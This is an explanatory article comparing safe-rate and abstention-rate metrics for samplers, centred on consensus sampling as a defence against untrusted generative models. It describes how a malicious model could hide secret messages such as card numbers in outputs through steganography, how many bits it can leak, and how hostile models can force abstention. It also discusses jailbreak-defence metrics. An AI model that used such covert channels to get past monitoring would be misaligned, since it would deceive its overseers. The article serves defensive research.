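# Measuring safe rate and abstention rate together when comparing samplers for generative models

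## What do safe rate and abstention rate measure?

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt. For a given prompt x, it defines a probability distribution that assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible output y. Using the model means drawing one output at random from this distribution. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A sampler is any procedure that takes a prompt and returns either one output or nothing. The simplest sampler draws once from one model and returns the result. More elaborate samplers draw repeatedly, use several models, or check a candidate before returning it.

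Safe rate and abstention rate describe samplers that sometimes return nothing. The abstention rate is the share of all runs that end without an output. The safe rate is meant to measure how often the sampler is safe, but papers differ in how they count the empty runs, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two samplers. Some count them as safe, others count them as failures to deliver, and others leave them out of the calculation.

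*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a sampler that can abstain, meaning that it returns nothing. It is designed for unsafe outputs that nobody can recognise by looking at them, such as an image that secretly encodes a credit card number or a long program with a planted security hole. Cryptographic results prove that no filter can detect some of this hidden content from the output alone. The sampler instead compares the probabilities that several models assign to the same candidate, and tends to release it only if enough of them could plausibly have produced it. When the models have no plausible outputs in common, there is no basis for trusting any candidate, so the sampler abstains. Commercial image generators also often abstain for more ordinary reasons, blocking a request and returning an error message or an empty result.

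### Three ways a run can end

Call it a run when one prompt goes in and one result, possibly empty, comes back. Kalai and colleagues write Y for the set of possible outputs, U for the unsafe ones among them, and ⊥ (read "bottom") for an abstention, which lies outside Y. Every run then ends in a safe output, an unsafe output or ⊥, and the shares of these outcomes sum to one:

s + u + a = 1

The safe-delivery rate is s, the unsafe-delivery rate (which the theory papers call the risk) is u, and the abstention rate is a. In the theory, these are probabilities for one fixed prompt, and they exist for any unsafe set U, even one whose members nobody could list. In an experiment, they are counts over many prompts and repeated draws, and a person or a program has to label each output.

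Four quantities pass for a "safe rate". The safe-delivery rate s is the share of all runs that return a safe output, so every abstention pulls it down. The non-unsafe rate is the share of all runs in which nothing unsafe comes out. It equals s + a, or 1 − u, and it treats every abstention as a success. The conditional safe rate divides safe outputs by delivered outputs, s / (s + u), and ignores abstentions. Finally, some papers report a conditional unsafe rate, u / (s + u), which a reader might subtract from one:

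1 − u / (s + u) = s / (s + u)

That equals the conditional safe rate, so the four quantities reduce to three numbers. The equality holds only if every delivered output has one of the two labels. If a study sets some outputs aside as unclear, the subtraction counts them as safe.

### How the rates fit together

Coverage, written c, is the share of runs that deliver something: c = s + u = 1 − a. With g for the conditional safe rate, the rest follows:

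- safe-delivery rate: s = c × g
- unsafe-delivery rate: u = c × (1 − g)
- non-unsafe rate: 1 − u = s + a

Kalai and colleagues give a theoretical counterpart to the product form. They split any sampler that may abstain into its "output rate", which is the same as coverage, and the distribution of its outputs when it delivers one. They prove that their measure of worst-case risk is proportional to the output rate, so a sampler can lower its risk without getting any better at telling safe outputs from unsafe ones. Suppose a sampler always delivers and is safe 90% of the time. If it then discards half of its outputs at random, its non-unsafe rate rises from 90% to 95%. Its conditional safe rate stays at 90%, because the discards don't depend on safety, and its safe-delivery rate falls to 45%.

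The safe-delivery rate is always the lowest of the three, the conditional safe rate is in the middle, and the non-unsafe rate is the highest. The highest and lowest differ by exactly the abstention rate, a. All three are equal when the sampler never abstains, so the distinction hardly arises for an ordinary sampler. A sampler that always abstains has a non-unsafe rate of 100%, a safe-delivery rate of zero and an undefined conditional safe rate (0/0).

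The three outcome shares sum to one, so two independent numbers determine all of them. If a paper reports its abstention rate and any one of the safe rates, and makes clear which safe rate it used, readers can calculate every other share and rate in this accounting. The only exception is the conditional safe rate when the sampler always abstains, because it is then undefined. Coverage and abstention rate together are not enough, since each is one minus the other.

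The conditional safe rate also depends on how results from several prompts are combined. Suppose a sampler runs 100 times on each of two prompts. On the first it gives 90 safe and 10 unsafe outputs, and on the second one safe output, one unsafe output and 98 abstentions. Pooling the runs gives a conditional safe rate of 91 out of 102, about 89%. Averaging the two prompts' rates, 90% and 50%, gives 70%. The safe-delivery rate is 45.5% either way, because it counts all 100 runs on each prompt. A paper that reports a conditional rate should therefore state which method it used.

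### A thousand runs

Suppose two samplers handle the same 1,000 requests. Sampler A returns 300 safe outputs and 20 unsafe ones, and abstains 680 times. Sampler B returns 900 safe outputs and 100 unsafe ones, and never abstains.

| Rate | Calculation for A | Sampler A | Sampler B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 680 / 1,000 | 68% | 0% |
| Coverage | 320 / 1,000 | 32% | 100% |
| Unsafe-delivery rate (risk) | 20 / 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
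| Non-unsafe rate | 980 / 1,000 | 98% | 90% |
| Conditional safe rate | 300 / 320 | 93.75% | 90% |
| Safe-delivery rate | 300 / 1,000 | 30% | 90% |

A paper could truthfully report sampler A's safe rate as 98%, 93.75% or 30%, depending on whether it used the non-unsafe rate, the conditional safe rate or the safe-delivery rate. Sampler B scores 90% on all three. A therefore beats B by 8 percentage points on the non-unsafe rate and by 3.75 points on the conditional safe rate, but trails it by 60 points on the safe-delivery rate.

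A's outputs are somewhat better than B's, but that explains only a small part of A's low risk. If A had delivered 320 outputs of B's quality, 32 would have been unsafe, compared with the 20 that were. By this calculation, A avoids 80 unsafe outputs, 68 by delivering fewer outputs and 12 by delivering better ones. A also delivers 600 fewer safe outputs. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the samplers are for. An empty reply does little harm if a person can step in, but rather more if the user needed an answer.

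### Where the terms come from

Long before generative AI, researchers reported how often systems abstained. The term *coverage* comes from work on classifiers that can decline to classify. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) credits the idea to Chow's rule, under which a classifier names the most probable class only if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise rejects the case. *SelectiveNet* (2019), which describes a neural network with a built-in reject option, cites El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) for the risk-coverage curve, which plots a model's risk at each level of coverage.

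In that literature, *risk* is the average loss over accepted cases only, whereas Kalai and colleagues define it over all runs, including abstentions. Sampler A has a risk of 2% by their definition and 6.25% by the older one. The 2% is the chance that a new request to A returns something unsafe, and the 6.25% is the chance that an output already received from A is unsafe. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends the older definition for the second situation, giving the example of a patient whose diagnosis an automated system has already accepted.

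Measuring safe rate and abstention rate together for samplers of generative models dates from November 2025, when Kalai, Kalai and Zamir analysed risk against abstention. They acknowledged that a sampler that always abstains counts as safe by definition but is useless. The revised version of their paper includes a small image experiment that reports both an abstention rate and an unsafe rate. It used 30 prompts and three sources of images, one of which hid a number in every image. Picking a source at random never abstained and returned an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling, on its strictest setting that could still return an image, abstained on 37% of the prompts and returned no unsafe images.

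The table omits the safe-delivery rates, but subtraction gives about 67% for the random pick and 63% for consensus sampling. The random pick, which has no safety mechanism, is therefore slightly ahead on this measure, though it is 33 points behind on the other two. The experiment was only a sanity check, and thirty prompts are far too few to separate 67% from 63%, but the reversal in the table of invented numbers for samplers A and B evidently also occurs in experimental results.

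*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui et al., December 2025, later in Findings of ACL 2026) reports a "safe rate" and an "abstention rate" side by side. Cui and colleagues note that abstention reduces their safe rate, which makes it a safe-delivery rate, although what they count as "safe" depends on which model produced the response.

Research on jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) mostly uses the opposite convention and counts refusals as safe. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a "Safe Rate" that includes refusals, so it corresponds to the non-unsafe rate. *TERM* (2026) reports much the same quantity as a "Defense Success Rate", the percentage of adversarial prompts whose responses block the harmful objective. This convention suits these studies because declining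 is often the right response to a harmful request. But it doesn't measure how often the model helps anyone, so *TERM* measures refusals of benign requests separately. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) also adds a refusal rate, to distinguish refusals from responses that comply and do no harm.

A single paper can use several denominators. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested models that handle both text and images. They report a "non-harmful rate" over all prompts and divide it into refusals and "pure safe generation". For one comparison, they use only non-refused samples as the denominator. Of the two commercial models tested, GPT-5 had the higher non-harmful rate on every task, but the split shows that most of the non-harmful results came from refusals.

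### Abstaining and refusing

The accounting above treats an *abstention* (⊥) as the absence of an output. A sentence such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is a text in Y, and the model assigns it a probability as it does to any other text. Here, an output of this kind is called a *refusal*.

Much of the literature defines abstention differently from Kalai and colleagues. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines it as "the refusal to answer a query" and includes replies that begin with "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models on questions that have no answer, also counts expressions of ignorance or uncertainty as abstention. This usage suits studies of whether a model can identify when it should not answer, but the resulting abstention rates measure something different from those of Kalai and colleagues.

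Lee and colleagues distinguish system-level refusals, in which a request is blocked and yields an error message or no output, from model-level refusals, in which the model responds with a written refusal. On tasks with text output, most of GPT-5's refusals were model-level, while most of Gemini-2.5's were system-level. On image tasks, both models had only system-level refusals. Neither kind helps the user, but only system-level refusals would count toward an abstention rate as defined here.

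Sampler A shows how much this matters. If it returned a polite refusal instead of each of its 680 empty results, and those refusals were labeled safe, it would have 980 safe outputs, 20 unsafe ones and no abstentions. Its safe-delivery rate would rise from 30% to 98%, and its abstention rate would fall from 68% to zero. It would then beat sampler B on every safe rate in the table without answering any additional requests.

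## How does consensus sampling trade risk against abstention?

Consensus sampling grew out of a method for keeping generative models from copying protected works. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) splits a training set into two halves, with each copyrighted work in only one of them, and trains a separate model on each half. If one model has memorised a novel, the other was not trained on it and is very unlikely to reproduce it. The paper's algorithm, CP-Δ, combines the two models, q₁ and q₂. In the version closest to consensus sampling, it weights each output y by the smaller of its two probabilities, min{q₁(y), q₂(y)}, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A passage that q₂ almost never produces therefore gets a weight close to zero, even if q₁ produces it half the time.

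Before rescaling, the weights sum to the *overlap* of the two models, which is the probability mass that both place on the same outputs. The overlap is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. Rescaling divides every weight by the overlap, so the combined model is at most 1/overlap times as likely to reproduce the novel as the model that never saw it. This factor is 2 when the overlap is one half and a million when the overlap is one millionth. When the overlap is 0, all the weights are 0 and cannot be rescaled.

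Vyas and colleagues also describe a practical way to sample from such a combination. A program draws a candidate from one model, accepts or rejects it by comparing probabilities, and repeats until it accepts one. The loop has no limit on rounds, so it runs for a long time when the overlap is low and forever when it is zero. Kalai and colleagues stop the loop after R rounds and return ⊥ if no candidate has been accepted. They also allow more than two models, some of which an adversary may control.

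### The algorithm

The sampler takes k models, a limit of R rounds, and the number s of models that the user assumes are safe. (This s is unrelated to the safe-delivery rate.) The user doesn't need to know which ones are safe. Every model must be able to draw an output for the prompt and compute the probability of an output that another model drew. The steps for one prompt are as follows.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a candidate y from it.
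2. Compute the probability that each of the k models assigns to y, and sort these probabilities from smallest to largest.
3. Divide the mean of the s smallest probabilities by the mean of all k. Return y with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If y does not pass, go back to step 1. After R failed rounds, return ⊥.

The ratio can't exceed 1, because the mean of the s smallest probabilities is never above the mean of all of them. It equals 1 when every model assigns the candidate y the same probability. When one model produces y often and the others almost never do, the s smallest probabilities are close to zero, and so is the ratio.

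The exact rates follow from one cancellation. In any round, the chance of drawing y as the candidate is the mean of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the ratio in step 3 removes that mean, so the chance that a given round returns y is

w(y) = [p₍₁₎(y) + … + p₍ₛ₎(y)] / s

where p₍₁₎(y) is the smallest of the k probabilities, p₍₂₎(y) the next smallest, and so on. Adding this up over all possible outputs gives Z, the chance that a round returns anything:

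Z = Σ w(y)

The rounds are independent, so the abstention rate is (1 − Z)^R. When the sampler returns an output, that output follows the distribution q*(y) = w(y) / Z, which does not depend on R.

The bound on risk takes two steps. The chance that any of R rounds returns an unsafe output is at most R times the chance in one round, which is the sum of w(y) over the unsafe set U. And for each y, the mean of the s smallest probabilities is no larger than the mean over any fixed group of s models, including the s safest. Therefore

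unsafe-delivery rate ≤ R × (mean risk of the s safest models)

Kalai and colleagues call a sampler *R-robust* if this inequality holds for every possible unsafe set. Consensus sampling is R-robust no matter how little the models overlap, and even if most of them are malicious, because it can abstain.

A limit set at a multiple of the safest models' risk is useful only if that risk is tiny. In a 2025 talk, Adam Kalai gave the example of a model with perhaps a 5% chance of being jailbroken. Multiplying by 10 gives a ceiling of 50%, which is too high to be useful. He thinks the method is useful for the undetectable harms described earlier, which an aligned model would produce with exponentially small probability.

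R-robustness also limits how much information a malicious model can leak. Kalai and colleagues prove that the sampler behaves exactly like one in which the safe models alone produce R candidates and the unsafe models can only influence which of them, or ⊥, the user receives. Choosing among these R + 1 results conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits. This limit is one bit at R = 1 and about 3.5 bits at R = 10, far too few to encode a credit card number.

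### An example with three outputs

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, a, b and u, and only u is unsafe. Models 1 and 2 count as safe because each produces u only 1% of the time. Model 3 always produces u. The user assumes that two of the three models are safe, so s = 2.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of being the candidate | Chance of passing | Chance that a round returns it |
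|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 33.3% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| b | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0 | 32.7% | 59.7% | 19.5% |
| u | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 34.0% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

For output a, the two smallest probabilities are 0 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.20. The mean of all three is 0.333, so a passes 60% of the time. For u, the two smallest are both 0.01 and the mean of all three is 0.34. Model 3's high probability for u makes it the most frequent candidate but also lowers its chance of passing, and the two effects cancel. A round returns u 1% of the time, the same rate as each safe model.

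The last column sums to Z = 0.405. The rates for different values of R follow.

| R | Abstention rate | Safe-delivery rate | Unsafe-delivery rate | Conditional unsafe rate | Guaranteed ceiling on unsafe delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 39.5% | 1.00% | 2.47% | 1% |
| 2 | 35.4% | 63.0% | 1.60% | 2.47% | 2% |
| 3 | 21.1% | 77.0% | 1.95% | 2.47% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 97.0% | 2.46% | 2.47% | 10% |

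Someone who saw only the unsafe-delivery rates would conclude that the sampler is about two and a half times safer at R = 1 than at R = 10. But a user who has received an output faces the same 2.47% chance that it is unsafe at every setting. For a fixed prompt, R changes how often the sampler delivers something and leaves the safety of what it delivers unchanged. Running the sampler at R = 1 gives the same result as running it at R = 10 and then throwing away a little under 60% of the deliveries at random. (Over many prompts Z varies, so R also changes which prompts get an answer, and pooled rates can shift for that reason.)

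The conditional unsafe rate of 2.47% is higher than the 1% of either safe model. Model 3 halves the chances of a and b by assigning them zero probability, but it could halve the chance of u in the same way only if it stopped producing u. The conditional unsafe rate is still lower than the 34% that would result from picking one of the three models at random.

At R = 10, the guaranteed ceiling of 10% is far above the actual rate. The same formulas give a tighter limit, because the unsafe-delivery rate can never exceed the conditional unsafe rate, which is at most the safest models' mean risk divided by Z. The true worst-case multiplier therefore levels off at 1/Z, here 2.47, however many rounds the sampler runs. As long as Z is above zero, a large enough R makes abstention as rare as the user likes. Reliable consensus sampling, the variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, instead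 uses the acceptance probabilities from failed rounds.

### Why the trade-off is optimal, and in what sense

Kalai and colleagues prove that no sampler can improve on this trade-off when risk is measured in the worst case. For each output and each group of s models, they divide the sampler's probability of returning the output by the group's mean probability of returning it. The largest such ratio is the sampler's worst-case factor, which is the smallest number R′ for which the sampler is R′-robust.

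Among samplers that never abstain, q* alone has the lowest worst-case factor, 1/Z. At every output q* can return, its probability is exactly 1/Z times the mean of the s smallest model probabilities, and no group of s models has a lower mean. Any other distribution must give at least one output more probability than q* does, since both sum to one. At that output, the ratio of its probability to the mean of the s smallest model probabilities is greater than 1/Z, so its worst-case factor is higher than that of q*.

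Abstention enters in a simple way. Because worst-case risk is proportional to coverage, as noted earlier, the factor is always the coverage multiplied by the factor of the delivered distribution. It follows that the best achievable factor at a given coverage is

worst-case factor = coverage / Z

and that the only way to achieve it is to deliver from q* and abstain otherwise. Consensus sampling does this at every R. It is therefore *Pareto optimal*: any sampler with less abstention has a higher worst-case factor, and any sampler with a lower factor abstains more.

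In the three-output example, the frontier is a straight line from a factor of 0 at zero coverage to 2.47 at full coverage. With R = 1, the sampler has 40.5% coverage and a factor of exactly 1. Each additional round moves it further up the line by a smaller step. The theorem is no basis for preferring one point on the line to another.

The result doesn't rule out a sampler that does better on both rates in a particular case. In the example, always using model 1 gives an abstention rate of zero and an unsafe-delivery rate of 1%. Consensus sampling can match that unsafe-delivery rate only at R = 1, where it abstains on 59.5% of runs. But always using model 1 works only because model 1 is safe. If models 2 and 3 were the safe pair and output a were unsafe, model 1 would return output a 60% of the time. That is three times the safe pair's 20% average, which is worse than a factor of 2.47. The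 optimality result applies to someone who knows s and the probabilities for the prompt, but doesn't know which models are safe or which outputs are unsafe. Someone with reliable information about either can do better.

### Choosing s

A small s looks like the cautious choice, because the guarantee then compares the sampler with fewer and safer models. At s = 1 the benchmark is the single safest model. The three-output example gives a warning here. These are its rates at R = 1 for each possible s:

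| s | Z | Abstention rate | Unsafe-delivery rate | Conditional unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.405 | 59.5% | 1% | 2.47% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 34% | 34% |

At s = 1, an output needs support from all three models. Model 3 gives a and b zero probability, so only u can pass. The guarantee holds because the unsafe-delivery rate is no higher than that of the safest model. But every output the sampler delivers is unsafe, and the risk is low only because it abstains 99% of the time. At s = 3, the ratio in step 3 is always 1, so the sampler picks a model at random and never abstains. It returns the unsafe output about a third of the time.

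An unsafe model can thus do damage by giving too little probability to good outputs as well as by giving too much to bad ones. In the extreme case, the safe models agree perfectly and the k − s unsafe ones give zero probability to nearly everything the safe models produce. Each safe output then has k − s zeros among its s smallest probabilities, and Z is roughly (2s − k)/s, which is 1/2 with two safe models out of three and 3/4 with four out of five. If half or fewer of the models are safe, Z falls to zero and the unsafe models can block every safe output.

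This is why the limit on abstention, unlike the limit on risk, needs a safe majority. To state it, Kalai and colleagues extend overlap to larger groups: for each output take the smallest probability that any model in the group assigns to it, and add these up. Now consider any group of k − s + 1 safe models. Only s − 1 models are outside it, so at least one of the s smallest probabilities must belong to a member of the group. The largest of those s probabilities is therefore at least the group's minimum, and their mean is at least that minimum divided by s. Summing over all outputs gives

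Z ≥ overlap / s and abstention rate ≤ (1 − overlap / s)^R

where the overlap is that of the best-matched group of this size. With three models of which two are safe, it is simply the overlap between the two safe ones. If they overlap by 20%, the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R, which is 90% for one round, 35% for ten and half a percent for fifty.

In the three-output example, models 1 and 2 overlap by 0.40 + 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.80. The bound gives Z ≥ 0.40, and the true value is 0.405. The bound is much looser when the safe majority is large. For four identical safe models and one hostile one, it gives Z ≥ 1/4, while the true value is about 3/4.

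### Two experiments

Kalai and colleagues also tested the mechanism on synthetic data, using strings of 64 bits. Three sources produce the strings, and s is 2. One safe source makes every string equally likely. In the other safe source, each bit has a 52% chance of being a one. The unsafe source sets m of the bits, at positions determined by a secret key, to spell a secret message, and picks the rest at random. A string from any source counts as unsafe if those m positions contain the message.

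Kalai and colleagues ran 20,000 trials for each combination of message length (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 bits) and R (1 to 5). The sampler suppressed long messages much more strongly than short ones, and larger R reduced abstention, as the theory predicts. If one ignores the slight bias of the second source, the formulas above give a conditional unsafe rate of 2/(2^m + 1).

| Message length m | Picking a source at random | Consensus sampling, conditional unsafe rate |
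|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 4 bits | 37.5% | 11.8% |
| 8 bits | 33.6% | 0.8% |
| 16 bits | 33.3% | 0.003% |

The sampler achieves nothing for a one-bit message. A random string contains the right bit half the time, so the safe sources often produce unsafe strings too. With a 16-bit message, the chance of a random match is one in 65,536, so a string containing the message almost certainly came from the unsafe source. This is the same condition as in Kalai's talk, that the method works against outputs that are rare under the safe models.

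Abstention, by contrast, rises with message length, because the unsafe source has less in common with the safe ones and supports fewer candidates. Under the same simplification, one round abstains 25% of the time for a one-bit message and 50% for a 16-bit message. The bias in the second source raises the 16-bit figure to about 56%.

The image test used Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens. Both safe sources were ordinary draws from this model with the same prompt. The unsafe source used a published steganography technique (a way to hide a message inside innocent-looking content) to encode an invented 20-digit card number in its images. Kalai and colleagues drew five images per source for each of the 30 prompts, and their decoder recovered the complete number from all 150 doctored images. The sampler did not return a doctored image at any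 R from 1 to 4.

The theory also predicts the abstention rate here. The two safe sources are the same model, so they overlap perfectly. The researchers made the unsafe source deterministic, so it assigns probability one to its own image and zero to every other. An ordinary image with probability p under the safe sources therefore has probabilities 0, p and p under the three sources. It is accepted with probability 3/4, the ratio of the mean of the two smallest probabilities, p/2, to the mean of all three, 2p/3. Two thirds of the candidates are ordinary images, so they contribute 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 to the overall acceptance probability, Z. The doctored images add practically nothing, so Z is about 1/2 and the abstention rate should be about 0.5^R.

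| R | Predicted abstention rate | Observed abstention rate | Prompts without an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 11 of 30 |
| 2 | 25% | 23% | 7 of 30 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% | 3 of 30 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0% | 0 of 30 |

The observed rates are all somewhat lower, but with 30 prompts, chance can easily account for that. A sampler that truly abstains half the time would leave 11 or fewer prompts empty in about one experiment out of ten, and one that abstains 6.25% of the time would leave none empty in about one out of seven. The last row doesn't show that four rounds eliminate abstention, since under the theory about one prompt in 16 should still come back empty.

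Because Z stays at 1/2 even for perfectly matched safe sources, allowing only one round is needlessly strict. Twenty rounds would reduce the predicted abstention rate to about one in a million. The upper bound on risk would be twenty times the chance that an ordinary image happens to decode to the right 67-bit number. That chance is about one in 10²⁰ if such images decode to random bits. In this case, extra rounds take more computing time but reduce safety very little.

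The safe sources in the image test were the same model, so the test could not show how much two separately trained models would overlap. The unsafe source was also easy to detect by comparing probabilities, because it was deterministic. A cleverer adversary would spread its probability over many images and imitate the safe models where it could.

### Long texts and low overlap

Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of small language models by the same procedure on two disjoint parts of C4, a large collection of web text, and measured how much their predictions for a single next token overlapped. The base-2 logarithm of 1/overlap averaged 0.508 bits for models with 125 million parameters and 0.228 bits for models with 350 million. These averages correspond to typical overlaps of about 70% and 85% per token. Vyas and colleagues recommend checking whether overlap continues to increase at larger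 model sizes.

Overlap multiplies across tokens, so an overlap of about 85% at each token (a loss of 0.228 bits) would shrink to about one in seven million over a 100-token text. With two models and s = 1, Z equals the overlap, so consensus sampling would typically need millions of rounds to return an output. Kalai and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that independently trained models may overlap very little on long outputs.

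That evidence is indirect because Vyas and colleagues measured single tokens and left the probabilities of whole strings to further work. Multiplying the overlaps of the tokens gives only a lower bound on the overlap of the text, because the differences partly cancel. For example, one model may give the third word a higher probability, and the other the tenth. In the 64-bit test, the two safe sources overlap by 98% on one bit. Raising that to the 64th power gives 27%, but their actual overlap on 64 bits is about 87%. By a normal approximation, the overlap falls to about 11% for 6,400 bits and to less than one in a million for 64,000.

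Unlike those bits, the words in a text depend on one another. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good language model tends to continue with whatever convention the text has already adopted. Suppose one model uses the serial comma in 70% of its texts and another in 30%, and both are consistent within each text. If they differ in nothing else, they overlap by 60% however long the texts are. The overlap between real models on long texts depends on how many of their differences are of this kind, and neither paper measures this overlap.

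For images, Vyas and colleagues did work with whole outputs. They trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, on small photographs plus many copies of two added images. They then used a threshold version of their method, which accepts a picture unless the full model is more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely to produce it as a model that never saw the image in question. At this threshold, 96.5% of the pictures passed, and none of 2,000 sampled pictures copied either image.

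A factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ would give no protection in most settings. Vyas and colleagues attribute part of its size to a technical obstacle, which is that they could compute probabilities only for the entire path from noise to picture, not for the picture itself. They also argue that the guarantee may still be meaningful, because a typical picture of this kind has a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, and 2⁵⁰¹ times that is negligible. This argument covers only exact copies. In practice, the threshold worked because the memorised images stood out clearly from all others, and an adversary would take care to avoid such a clear difference.

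One way around low overlap is to look for agreement at each token instead of over the whole text. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate model on each of several datasets. For each possible next token, they take the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, then rescale these values to sum to one. In one of their tests, two models have both learned to end with a joke, but one begins almost every response with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Whole responses from the two models rarely match, so by the formulas above, consensus sampling with s = 1 should abstain nearly always. The token-by-token rule can continue past the first word and keep the joke.

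Rescaling at each step weakens the guarantee for the text as a whole, because each rescaling raises the probabilities a little and the increases accumulate. This is explicit in *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), whose method keeps a risky model close to a safe one. It allows a fixed average divergence per token, so the divergence allowed for the whole text is that amount multiplied by the maximum length. The method always produces a text, but the limit on the text's risk loosens as the maximum length increases.

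### Raising the overlap, or relaxing the rule

Kalai and colleagues treat low overlap as a problem for further research. They cite copyright protection as a precedent, where researchers developed more practical methods after Vyas and colleagues proposed a strict framework. In sample outputs from *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), for example, the newer method, CP-Fuse, reproduces considerably less memorised text than CP-Δ.

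The easiest remedy is to restrict the task. Two models that must answer yes or no have only two possible outputs, and chemical formulas or proper names leave little room for differences in wording. For free text, one could run a single model under different system instructions, each written to prevent a different kind of harm. Vyas and colleagues also made their diffusion models more similar by training them with the same random noise.

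A more ambitious proposal is to steer all the models toward one *canonical* distribution for each prompt. Kalai and colleagues suggest building it around a small model that is too weak to hide messages or subtle flaws in its outputs. Several large models could give the small model short hints for writing the answer, or check whether its answer is valid. If the task is to prove a theorem, the canonical distribution could be the small model's own distribution restricted to valid proofs. The small model would rarely find such a proof by itself, so the large models would have to search for one. Alternatively, developers could train large models to give valid answers while staying close to the small one. The paper reports no tests of these ideas.

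Models from different developers, trained in different ways, are less likely to share a flaw, but they also overlap less. Models derived from a common ancestor overlap more, but any flaw they inherited counts as consensus.

The other option is to accept candidates more readily. Kalai and colleagues describe a slack parameter L, which multiplies the ratio in step 3 by 2^L and caps the result at 1. When Z is very small, this can make a round up to 2^L times as likely to return something. The ceiling on risk also rises by a factor of 2^L, and a malicious model can leak up to L more bits. Running 2^L times as many rounds would reach the same ceiling, but much more slowly.

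In the three-output example, one round with L = 1 abstains 32% of the time instead of 59.5%, but the unsafe-delivery rate doubles to 2% and the conditional unsafe rate rises from 2.47% to 2.94%. With L = 5, the sampler abstains on only 2% of runs, but 32.7% of its deliveries are unsafe, hardly better than picking a model at random. Extra rounds (R) also reduce abstention, but without the change slack causes in the share of deliveries that are unsafe. Slack also takes the sampler off the optimal line, since extra rounds could reach the same coverage with a lower worst-case factor.

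The argument for slack is that the guarantee may be too pessimistic. An adversary who doesn't know what the safe models would produce will have difficulty imitating them, and its outputs may overlap with theirs so little that even a lenient rule rejects them. Kalai and colleagues compare this to differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting individuals in a dataset, where practitioners often find that settings much looser than the theory recommends protect privacy well enough. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but a worst-case guarantee against undetectable harm is valuable because it doesn't require guessing what the adversary knows, and relying on slack does.

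### What the guarantee takes for granted

The guarantee is relative to the safest s models, so it is weak if those models are unsafe. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not justify the assumption that s of the models are safe, and they offer no way to train such models. If every model has a 5% chance of writing insecure code, the sampler will treat insecure code as output that all the models agree on.

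The guarantee also applies to only one output at a time. A model that can leak one bit per output could, over 67 outputs, leak as much information as the card number in the image test contains. Unsafe deliveries also accumulate with repeated use. It is an open question how to extend the method to long interactions or to AI agents that take many actions in sequence.

Finally, some harms can't be traced to a set of unsafe outputs. If a model recommends men for promotion more often than equally qualified women, each recommendation may be unobjectionable, and the harm lies in the overall pattern. Consensus sampling evaluates one candidate at a time by its probability, so neither its risk nor its abstention rate would reflect this harm.

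## Is a sampler that never abstains safer?

Consensus sampling keeps its risk low partly by returning nothing, and when the models overlap little, it returns nothing most of the time. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* presents reliable consensus sampling, which is meant to avoid these abstentions. It runs the same R rounds, but if they all fail, it returns one of the candidates it rejected, so its abstention rate is always zero. Cui and colleagues report that its safe rate is also several times that of consensus sampling. In the same experiments, though, the unsafe-delivery rate appears to roughly double on average.

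### The argument for always answering

Cui and colleagues take much of their vocabulary from distributed computing, which studies how computers can work together when some of them fail or send false information. In that field, a protocol is *safe* if nothing bad ever happens and *live* if something useful eventually does, so a protocol that does nothing is safe but not live. A *Byzantine* component is one that may behave in any way, and Cui and colleagues use the word for models that an adversary fully controls.

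Cui and colleagues favor liveness because people deploy models to do mathematics, medical diagnosis and programming, not only to avoid harm. The reply ⊥ is the same for every prompt and helps with none of these tasks, so they consider abstention unacceptable for ordinary work. The theory of consensus sampling also supports liveness. If half or more of the models are hostile, they can block every safe output, so an adversary who can't make the sampler return anything harmful can still shut it down, which is impossible if the sampler always answers.

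This shows that abstention has drawbacks, but not that every answer is better than none. Medical diagnosis is an awkward example, since a patient may well be better off with a referral to a doctor than with a diagnosis the models could not agree on. Kalai and colleagues think some abstention is unavoidable, because a brilliant output that only one model could have produced might come from the malicious model. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator adopted by the American standards agency NIST. It looked like the most elegant design available, but years later it turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

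### The trace phase

Cui and colleagues replace abstention with a step they call the *trace* phase. The whole procedure uses k models, of which the user assumes s are safe.

1. Run up to R rounds of consensus sampling and return the first candidate that passes. Store each rejected candidate in a buffer, together with its acceptance probability.
2. If all R rounds fail, sort the buffer by acceptance probability and keep the s highest entries, or the whole buffer if R is smaller than s.
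3. For each remaining candidate, add up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assign to it.
4. Return the candidate with the largest sum.

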